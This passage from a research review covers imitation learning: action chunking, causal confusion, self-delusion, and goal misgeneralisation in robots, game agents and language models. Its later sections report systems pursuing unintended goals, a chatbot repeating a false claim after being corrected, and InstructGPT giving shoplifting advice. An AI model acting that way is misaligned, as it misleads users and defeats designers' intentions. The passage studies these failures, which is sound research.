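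The stability assumption may not describe real manipulation well. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested it on twelve simulated tasks by adding an error of roughly the policy's usual size to a single action. The robot then either carried out the remaining actions or replanned at every step. In most states, the deviation changed too little or too erratically to classify. In the rest, it grew more often than it decayed, and replanning rarely turned growth into decay. Most of the growth came soon after the disturbance, so short measurements exaggerate it. Even so, clearly stable states were rare, and chunking works well on several of these tasks, so something other than stability must contribute to its success.

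### Why chunking works on robots

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested three common explanations: that chunks keep successive actions consistent, that they reduce the number of decisions, and that predicting them helps the network learn better internal features. Most of the tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

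The main comparison was with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. Such a policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one and does not fix a sequence of actions in advance, so it should do badly if consistency or fewer decisions were essential. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best chunk length or delay for each benchmark.

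| | Newest observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better. Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old information can help. The first is that people pause during demonstrations. In a drawer-opening task, the operator reaches the handle, waits for several steps and then pulls. The camera images hardly change during the wait, so a policy that receives only the newest image learns to choose randomly between waiting and pulling. An image from before the pause, combined with a known delay, shows when to pull.

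The other reason is that an older observation contains less accumulated error, so it is closer to what the expert would have seen. In a worst-case analysis, the shortfall of an ordinary policy can grow like 2ᵀ. If the policy predicts the later actions equally well, using either chunks or a delay of k steps gives a bound of order (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 20 and k = 10, that is 121 instead of about a million. Pauses alone could not explain the results, because chunking also helped on several tasks where the newest image predicted the operator's actions almost as well as an older one. Training on chunks had no meaningful advantage over training a delayed policy directly, which is evidence against the explanation that chunking helps by producing better internal features.

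On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay gave only part of the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to "implicit ensembling". An ensemble combines several predictors so that their individual errors matter less. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from observations of many ages, so it resembles a set of policies with different delays. When they picked a delay at random for each step, they recovered nearly all the benefit of chunking. The same was true on a real robot arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup.

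The comparison with an ensemble is helpful but inexact. Averaging the predictions, a standard way to use an ensemble, gave a success rate of only 42.2% on Tool Hang, but combining separately trained chunked policies raised it to 87.6%. The findings also depend on how often the robot acts. The experiments used 15 to 20 actions a second, and at 50 to 60 a delayed policy no longer matched chunking.

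*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, also from August 2026, puts more weight on the policy's limited memory. Its main experiments varied the expert while giving policies only the last two camera frames. On a simulated furniture task, one scripted expert used only information in those two frames, and policies trained on its demonstrations did best when they replanned after every action. When the experimenters added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, policies did better if they executed more actions before replanning, as they did with human demonstrations. With frequent replanning, a typical failure was to line up the table leg repeatedly without ever inserting it.

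Compounding error mattered mainly when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even policies trained on the simpler expert did best when they executed four actions at a time, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. Three rounds of expert corrections, using a variant of DAgger, hardly changed the best execution horizon.

Longer memory reduced the need for chunks. When a real robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-frame policy executed eight actions at a time and succeeded in 75% of trials. An eight-frame policy that executed two at a time succeeded in 90%. With 20 trials for each, that difference could be chance, but the simulated tasks showed the same shift towards executing fewer actions at a time. A twelve-frame policy did worse than the eight-frame one on the pill task, probably because longer histories require more data.

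These results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even though their expert needed no memory and the policy received the full state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests that compounding error was unusually important in that experiment because there were few demonstrations. Scarce data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues found that policies with a full history usually performed very poorly, since they used only 50 demonstrations per task. Varying memory, chunk length and the amount of data together on Tool Hang could settle much of the disagreement.

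Chunks, delays, longer memory and deliberate disturbances help a policy carry out the behaviour in its recordings, but they don't determine which of the recorded tasks it carries out. If the kitchen operators repeated their hundred demonstrations while software nudged the arm, the new recordings would contain many examples of steadying a tilting bowl. But the lamp would still be on mostly in the drawer runs, so an arm that used the lamp to choose its task would drop fewer bowls but still take them to the wrong place.

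## How can a clone predict the expert well and still act on the wrong cues?

In the recordings, the lamp helps predict what the operators do but does not influence them. An arm that picks its destination by the lamp shows causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a feature that correlates with the expert's action without causing it.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

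### Why held-out recordings don't reveal the problem

Drivers usually brake for many frames in a row. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver brakes, the brake light is on in the next image, and the driver keeps braking because the pedestrian is still there. The previous state and action therefore influence both the light and the next action. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Because of it, the light predicts braking very well, even though switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

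The same driver controls the car in held-out recordings, so the brake indicator light still depends on the driver's last action and still predicts the next one. Once the clone takes over, the light depends on the clone's last action. Suppose the driver starts or stops braking at 2% of time steps. A policy that reads the last action off the light and repeats it matches the driver at the other 98%. On the road, it keeps repeating its own first action, so if it starts with the brake released, it never brakes. A policy that responds to the road and errs at 3% of time steps would score worse on the recordings but could drive much better.

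De Haan and colleagues distinguish p(A | X), the probability of an action when the expert happens to observe X, from p(A | do(X)), the probability when an experimenter sets X directly. Cloning estimates the first, but a policy that faces distribution shift needs the second. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a model can estimate the second correctly for every input only if it has identified which inputs influence the expert.

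Statistical tests on the recordings may not identify the true causes of the expert's actions either. In MountainCar, a simple control task in which a weak car must climb a hill, the expert's previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, while the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard test checks whether a variable still carries information once the previous state and action are known. All three variables then carried less than 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determine them, so the test would have found no causes.

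### More input, worse performance

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five tasks. They added it to the state as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and showed it as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The comparison policies had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, but did not receive the previous action.

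All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's reward, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss but also earned less reward.

The experimenters planted those cues, but ordinary inputs can have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a result by Wang and colleagues, who cloned driving in a realistic video game with and without the car's recent path as an input. Adding the path lowered perplexity on held-out data (a measure of prediction error) from 0.989 to 0.834, but the clone drove worse. The distance driven fell from 268.95 to 144.92, interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94, and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, although the collision counts varied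 widely.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) list later examples in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. Copying, in addition to scarce data, may help explain why policies with a full history did so badly in the robot experiments of Lazzati and colleagues.

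### A policy for each possible set of causes

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues treat the causes as unknown and search for them. Each of n input variables either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. MountainCar with the previous action as an input has three variables, so it has eight graphs. During training, they repeatedly draw a graph at random, set the excluded variables to zero and give the network an extra input that shows which variables were excluded. A single network learns a policy for every graph this way.

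There are two ways to choose among these policies:

- Expert queries. The developers run a mixture of the policies, find the states where they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. They prefer the graphs whose policies agree with the answers.
- Trial runs. The developers run the policy for one graph at a time and record the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each variable helps or harms, and later runs favour the more promising graphs.

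The regression matters because the number of graphs grows fast with the number of variables. With 30 variables there are more than a billion graphs, but the regression has only 30 weights to estimate.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes and identified the correct causes. Expert queries recovered part of the lost reward and required far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, trial runs helped but expert queries didn't. In Pong, trial runs led the method to discard the symbol and keep the ball and the paddles.

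The search requires either an expert it can query or a reward, and ordinary cloning needs neither. It also assumes that each variable describes one aspect of the scene, which isn't true of camera pixels. So for the games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers meant to vary independently. When they deliberately mixed the three MountainCar variables, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) proposes a way to learn the causal links between a robot's observations and its actions without first separating the variables.

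### Confounding, or too little data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but deny that confounding explains them. In the experiments above, the recordings include the previous state and action, so no common cause is hidden. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, cloning would learn the driver's actual rule. The driving data even contain counterexamples to the brake-light rule, because the light is still off whenever the driver starts braking. But if the driver starts braking at 1% of time steps, a policy with too little data or capacity can get those steps wrong with little effect on its score. Spencer and colleagues see this as ordinary policy-induced shift, made worse because the policy's last action feeds into its next input.

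The guarantee of Foster and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A policy that copies the last action acts differently from the driver at some point in nearly every run, so training under the log loss would rule it out, given enough demonstrations and a policy class that contains the driver's rule.

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- Easy: the policy class contains the expert. Enough data and a flexible network solve the problem.
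- Goldilocks: the class doesn't contain the expert, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the clone will reach. No state is more than C times as common in the clone's runs as in the expert's.
- Hard: the class doesn't contain the expert, and the clone reaches states that the expert never visits. Only an expert who can answer questions about those states can prevent quadratic growth.

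In the Goldilocks regime, plain cloning has an extra cost of at most TCuε, where u is again the most that one wrong action can add. With T = 100, C = 5, u = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 5 steps, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to remove the factor C. They run the clone in it, find the states it visits too often, and give more weight to the expert's recorded actions in those states. A car that copies its last action would spend many simulated steps with its brake light off while driving towards a pedestrian, so the few recorded frames of that situation would count for much more in training.

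The usual benchmarks could not show the benefit, because plain cloning already did too well on them. The table gives average rewards after training on 25 expert runs.

| | Expert | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
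| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

On MountainCar, giving the clone the previous action as an input did no harm, contrary to the earlier result. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger optimisation and different networks. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and are "too easy" to show the failures seen in real driving. The lower scores on Walker2d and Ant could be a mild form of the problem, but the runs varied too much to be sure.

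This evidence supports their view that a visible cue misleads a clone only when data or capacity is limited. The dispute matters less to developers than its wording suggests, because both groups agree that held-out error is misleading here, and both remedies need an expert, a reward or a simulator in addition to the recordings. Spencer and colleagues also concede that if the common cause is hidden, cloning can fail even with unlimited data.

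### Facts that only the expert knows

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a minimal example of such a hidden fact. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from many recordings of this, but they don't show how the expert knew.

The model works perfectly as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box held the prize in every recording, but the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, but that inference was valid only for the expert's choices, because the expert knew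 the location.

The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, do(a). The action's consequences can change the probabilities for the hidden fact, but the action itself does not.

The error is worse when choices repeat. In a second example, an expert plays a machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1, so seeing the expert choose an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any one other arm, by six. A pull that doesn't pay should divide those odds by three. A model that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies them by six, so it doubles the odds of an arm that has just failed to pay.

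Ortega and colleagues ran each model three times for 20 rounds. In one run, the model that counted its own choices as evidence pulled a bad arm 19 times, although that arm paid out only five times. In another run it settled on a different bad arm, and in the third it happened to find the best one. The model that treated its choices as interventions pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

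A language model can make the same mistake, because its own earlier words become part of the text from which it predicts the next ones. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that wrongly says there are cheeseburgers on the menu, then repeats the claim after the customer corrects it. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden fact clear.

More recordings don't help, even if they contain every possible sequence of actions and outcomes, because the expert's knowledge shaped all of them. DAgger-style corrections help because an expert who knows that the prize is in box 2 will keep recommending box 2 after the model has opened box 1, so the model learns that its own choice carried no information. This benefit is separate from DAgger's usual advantage, which would disappear if a clone could match the expert's predictions exactly. The corrections would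 still be necessary in that case.

Suppose the kitchen recordings had left out the operators' instructions. The arm picks up the bowl and, by chance, starts towards the drawer. If the policy's input includes its past movements, those movements now match only the drawer recordings, so it almost always continues to the drawer.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) shows that remembering the past can help and harm a clone at the same time. In its example, an airline's experts know the seasonal demand when they set profit margins, but the data don't include it. The recorded prices also include fluctuating operating costs, which the experts didn't know when they set the margins. Past prices help a clone infer the season, but they also help it predict the cost fluctuations, which it then reproduces as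 if the experts had intended them.

Their method assumes that such noise fades after k steps. A history that stops k steps ago still contains some information about the season but none about the current noise, so they train the policy on continuations that a second model generates from that older history. In the pricing simulation, ordinary clones did little better than random, with or without the history. The new method came closest to the expert, especially at k = 1. By k = 20 it had lost most of its advantage over a method that ignores the season, because old history contains little information about current demand. The method also requires that the noise is added to the intended action and that k is known, which data generally can't confirm.

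*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) studies a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the clone has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot, so the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns in the recordings. When the wind changes, a clone that relies on the compass turns into walls. Imitation methods that ignored the causal structure had success rates near zero.

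Applying a graphical rule to a correct diagram of what influences what shows that the clone should ignore the compass. A clone that did so reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze of about 300 steps, but 71.2% in a large one of about 700. With a humanoid body and more than 1,000 steps, it reached 30.8%. The harder body probably accounts for some of that last drop. But in the large maze, the clone visibly drifted off the expert's path and couldn't return, so using the right cues does not prevent compounding error. To deal with both problems, Tagor and colleagues combined the rule with practice in the environment and reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

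### Telling the policy which features matter

Sometimes nothing is hidden, but the recordings never separate the right cue from a wrong one. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 centimetres to the left of the cup, the gripper's target could be

w × (cup position) + (1 − w) × (bowl position + 10),

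and every value of w fits the recordings perfectly. More recordings of the same arrangement can't determine w. The coverage that Spencer and colleagues require is missing, so their argument for more data doesn't apply.

Dai and colleagues ask demonstrators to identify the relevant objects by attaching small markers to them and describing their actions aloud. The software hides the rest of the image while the policy learns. A second network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot doesn't need markers after training. In four tasks with a real robot arm, the researchers paired the target with an irrelevant object during training, such as a yellow cup behind a red button, but not during testing. Their method succeeded more often than both alternatives on every task.

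In one simulated task, robots trained with the red block at the left or right of the table had to pick it up from the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the new method nearly always succeeded, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. But the new method's training also included labelled images of the block in other places, so better cues may not explain the whole difference. *GABRIL* (2025) requires less deliberate effort from demonstrators because it uses records of where they look to steer the policy towards the relevant features.

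Developers can also remove a misleading input. Guo and colleagues add a small network that corrects a large robot model whose weights stay fixed. When an operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model proposed. If the small network also receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel the proposal exactly. They prove that its task is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which is too much to learn from a few takeovers. Without that input, their system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data. This compares the whole system with the uncorrected model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the input.

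### When a wrong cue produces orderly behaviour

Causal confusion can look like incompetence or like skilled pursuit of a different goal, depending largely on how the cue behaves once the clone is in control. If the cue follows the clone's own last action, as the brake light does, the clone tends to keep doing whatever it is already doing. The car never brakes, or it brakes and never sets off again, and no destination explains both. If the cue varies for unrelated reasons, like the compass in the wind, the clone makes turns that don't take it toward any particular destination.

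The clone's behaviour stays orderly when the cue is constant throughout a run and the recordings include a complete, successful performance for each of the cue's values. The kitchen lamp meets both conditions, so the arm heads for the same destination at every step and can use everything it learned about reaching the drawer. If the lamp flickered, the arm might turn back and forth between the drawer and the stove.

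The policy must also rely on one cue consistently. Suppose someone moves the bowl 20 centimetres further from the cup. With w = 0, the gripper goes smoothly to the usual spot beside the bowl, 20 centimetres from the cup. With w = 0.5, it closes on empty counter 10 centimetres from the cup, a spot that matches neither cue. Both policies fitted the recordings equally well. In a user study by Dai and colleagues, a plain clone made an orderly error like the first policy's, picking up a cup correctly but carrying it to the wrong place instead of the coffee machine.

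Self-delusion can create a consistent cue even when the scene contains none. The arm trained on recordings without instructions would complete either task neatly, but its first random movement would determine which one.

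## When is a failure the pursuit of a wrong goal rather than incompetence?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test with two conditions. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation in a new environment if it earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is better explained by a mixture of goal-seeking agents than by a mixture of arbitrary rules. The second condition is needed because orderly movement alone doesn't show that a policy is pursuing a goal. For example, a toy car that turns right whenever it touches a wall moves in an orderly way, but its movement can be explained without a goal.

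### Two ways to explain a run

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. An agent description states what the system is trying to achieve, while a device description states a rule that maps each input to an output. Either kind can fit any policy, so an observer asks which kind makes the observed run, τ, more probable.

- The agent mixture starts from a list of possible goals, each with a weight for how plausible it seems beforehand. For each goal R, the observer works out how probable the run would be if a fairly competent agent were pursuing R, and then takes the weighted average: p(τ | agent) = Σ w(R) · p(τ | R).
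- The device mixture does the same for a list of fixed rules d: p(τ | device) = Σ w(d) · p(τ | d).

If the agent mixture gives the higher probability, the observer can also infer which goal the policy seems to be pursuing. To get the posterior over goals, the observer multiplies each goal's weight by p(τ | R) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Goals that would have led to different moves lose most of their weight.

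The evidence for a goal comes from suitable actions in many different situations. Suppose a robot on a grid makes ten moves, each the single best move towards a certain square. The observer considers 20 equally plausible goals and assumes that an agent picks the best move with probability 0.9. The correct goal alone then contributes 0.9¹⁰/20, or about 0.017, to the agent mixture. For the device mixture, the observer gives equal weight to every rule that assigns one of four moves to each kind of situation. If the run includes eight kinds of situation, only one rule in 4⁸ produces all the observed moves, a probability of about 0.000015, so the agent explanation is favoured by a factor of over a thousand. If the robot was in a corridor and met only two kinds of situation, the device mixture gives 1/16, or about 0.06, and the device explanation is favoured.

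Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on scripted runs in a grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
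| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralisation and the third is incompetence, but these cases were designed to be clear. For realistic environments, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful list of weighted goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They therefore base their conclusions about trained agents on watching the agents and running follow-up tests.

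In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a broader definition that covers any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model's behaviour in a new setting is consistent with an unintended goal and not with the intended one, *although the model is capable of the intended task*. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little extra training would quickly get the model to do it.

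The capability condition changes how some failures are classified. Suppose the kitchen lamp is on, the instruction is to put the bowl on the stove, and a new shelf prevents the arm from reaching the stove. If the arm takes the bowl to the drawer, the failure could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability.

### Coins, mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained all their game agents with reinforcement learning, not cloning. The agents practised on many randomly generated levels, saw only the screen, and received a reward for reaching the goal.

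In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The reward was correct throughout training, since the agent earned it only by touching the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident.

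Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere.

Both "run to the right" and "reach the wall beside the coin's old position" fit the original agent's behaviour. To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have attributed the wrong goal to the policy.

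In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner did not fully eliminate this behaviour until the region was quite large.

The second maze had no such position cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow line placed at random, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the only path to the gem led through the line. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers meant "line" or "yellow thing", and the training reward doesn't distinguish the two.

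Such agents may appear to favour colour over shape because of something more arbitrary, the colour channel they use to find the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, after training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The agent receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object shows up in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the goal through the green channel can therefore detect a yellow gem but not a red line. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line, as if they favoured shape.

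Agents trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels, developed different preferences. The choice of channel explained only part of this variation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in its mazes, so neither preference is a general rule.

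In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In these levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Chasing those pictures doesn't help open chests, but it fits a policy that moves towards anything that looks like a key.

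In all these games, low reward could still come from incompetence. One way to check is to score the policy on the suspected proxy goal as well, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does when evaluating minimax regret training. A high proxy score alongside a low score on the true goal is evidence that the policy is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

### A bad guide and a needless question

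The experimenters had arranged those failures, but Shah and colleagues also describe one that nobody had planned. An agent trained by reinforcement learning had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It usually had a partner that visited them correctly, so it learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters substituted a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. By contrast, when the experimenters turned its view upside down, the agent failed through incompetence, getting stuck near the edge of the map.

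Their language-model example uses prompting instead of reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues in its prompt. In each, the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew all the variables. But in all ten examples a question came before the answer, so "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted them as well as the intended rule did. This case is close to cloning because the model learned the task from demonstrations, although its weights didn't change.

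Shah and colleagues are less sure about InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative because most of its training questions were harmless. However, the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice. The training signal itself would then have been wrong, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification.

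### Why demonstrations don't settle the goal

The experiments on coins and mazes don't show how often a clone would fail in this way, but the reason such failures are possible also applies to cloning. The cloning loss depends only on what a policy does in the recorded situations, so two policies that give the same probabilities there have the same loss, whatever they do elsewhere. If a skilled player recorded ten million CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, reaching the coin and running to the end would require the same actions in all of them. More recordings of the same kind couldn't distinguish between the two goals, as with the cup that always stood next to a bowl.

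Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under all the training conditions. Suppose that a training method might return any policy that is optimal in training, and that under some other conditions, pursuing the second goal would give very poor results by the standard of the first. They prove that the method may then return a policy that pursues the second goal under those conditions. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to a method that reliably favours the intended goal among those that fit the training conditions.

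An example by Shah and colleagues comes closer to imitation than the games do. An assistant learns to book flights by looking for weights on three features that explain Alice's past choices. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. In one recorded choice, she chose a non-stop night flight that cost 7 over two one-stop flights, one at night for 4 and one in the daytime for 8. By her weights, the three flights score −10, −12 and −13, so she chose the one with the highest score.

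But weights of +1, −5 and +2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, which lead to the same choice, and these weights also fit Alice's other recorded choice. An assistant with these weights has correctly learned that Alice dislikes stops, but it has also learned that she likes expensive night flights, when in fact she dislikes them. If all the flights on offer are non-stop, it will book the worst one for her.

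When the training data fit more than one goal equally well, which goal the policy learns depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning the tendencies that come from its architecture, input format and training procedure. It also depends partly on chance, as it did on the random seeds in the colour experiments. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to be more likely to adopt proxies that depend on simpler features or that bring rewards more often. Only the first expectation applies to cloning, which has no rewards. In the kitchen, a lamp is a bright patch in a fixed part of the image, while an instruction is a sentence that the policy has to connect to objects. A policy that takes its destination from the lamp is in effect using it as a second, implicit task input.

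A policy can learn the wrong goal even if the right one fits the demonstrations slightly better. In ten of the hundred kitchen demonstrations, the lamp indicated a different destination from the operators'. Suppose a policy ignores the instruction and gives probability 0.9 to the destination the lamp indicates. At the step where the two routes divide, its average penalty is about 0.33, compared with almost zero for a policy that follows the instruction. Spread over a run of 100 steps, that is about 0.003 per step. Enough training should remove the difference, but it is a small part of the loss while the arm is still learning to grip and lift.

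Shah and colleagues observed something similar in a game where agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields against monsters. Agents that trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after they had destroyed all the monsters. They had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so their training contained evidence of the right goal, but a preference for shields had reduced their reward only slightly. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem. The agents had created the new situation themselves by destroying the monsters, so policy-induced shift can expose a wrong goal as well as cause clumsy errors.

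Cloned policies are less reliably competent in unfamiliar situations than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues list training varied enough to produce robust skills as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation. Their agents learned those skills through practice, which included getting into trouble and recovering from it. A clone trained on a narrow set of recordings may get stuck at the first unfamiliar obstacle, in which case its behaviour won't show which goal it would have pursued.

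### Doesn't any behaviour fit some goal?

If any goal is allowed, the distinction between incompetence and pursuing a wrong goal disappears, because any failure can be described as pursuing some goal. An arm that drops the bowl can be described as pursuing the goal of having the bowl on the floor, and an arm that jerks about aimlessly as pursuing the goal of making exactly those movements.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that every measure of goal-directedness needs a way to avoid this result. With their measure, researchers can exclude goals that refer to the actions themselves and consider only outcomes they choose, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese. The score is how much better they can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it pursues that outcome than by guessing at random. If the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or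 the right, a mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice, and a mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. A policy gets little credit for reaching an outcome that most policies would reach anyway.

In the agent and device comparison, a goal tailored to fit the observed movements has no advantage, because specifying it takes as much detail as describing the movements. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a falling stone, whose parabolic path is explained by Newton's laws but not by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally short. Describing the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a device takes a very long list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a great deal. In Orseau and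 colleagues' grid experiments, a system that ran in circles and one that turned at every wall were both classified as devices. Another system was classified as an agent even though it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

These verdicts depend on the observer's lists and weights, as Orseau and colleagues say. Their list contained four goals, one for each balloon. If it had included "stay beside a wall", the wall-follower might have counted as an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither behaviour nor a policy's internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness.

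Developers can attribute a goal to a policy if that goal predicts what the policy will do next. Brown and Young tested this for 108 maze agents, each trained to reach a single object per maze, with some trained on a second object afterwards. They put pairs of objects in new mazes and used the results from three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. About 90% of the predictions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Some preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

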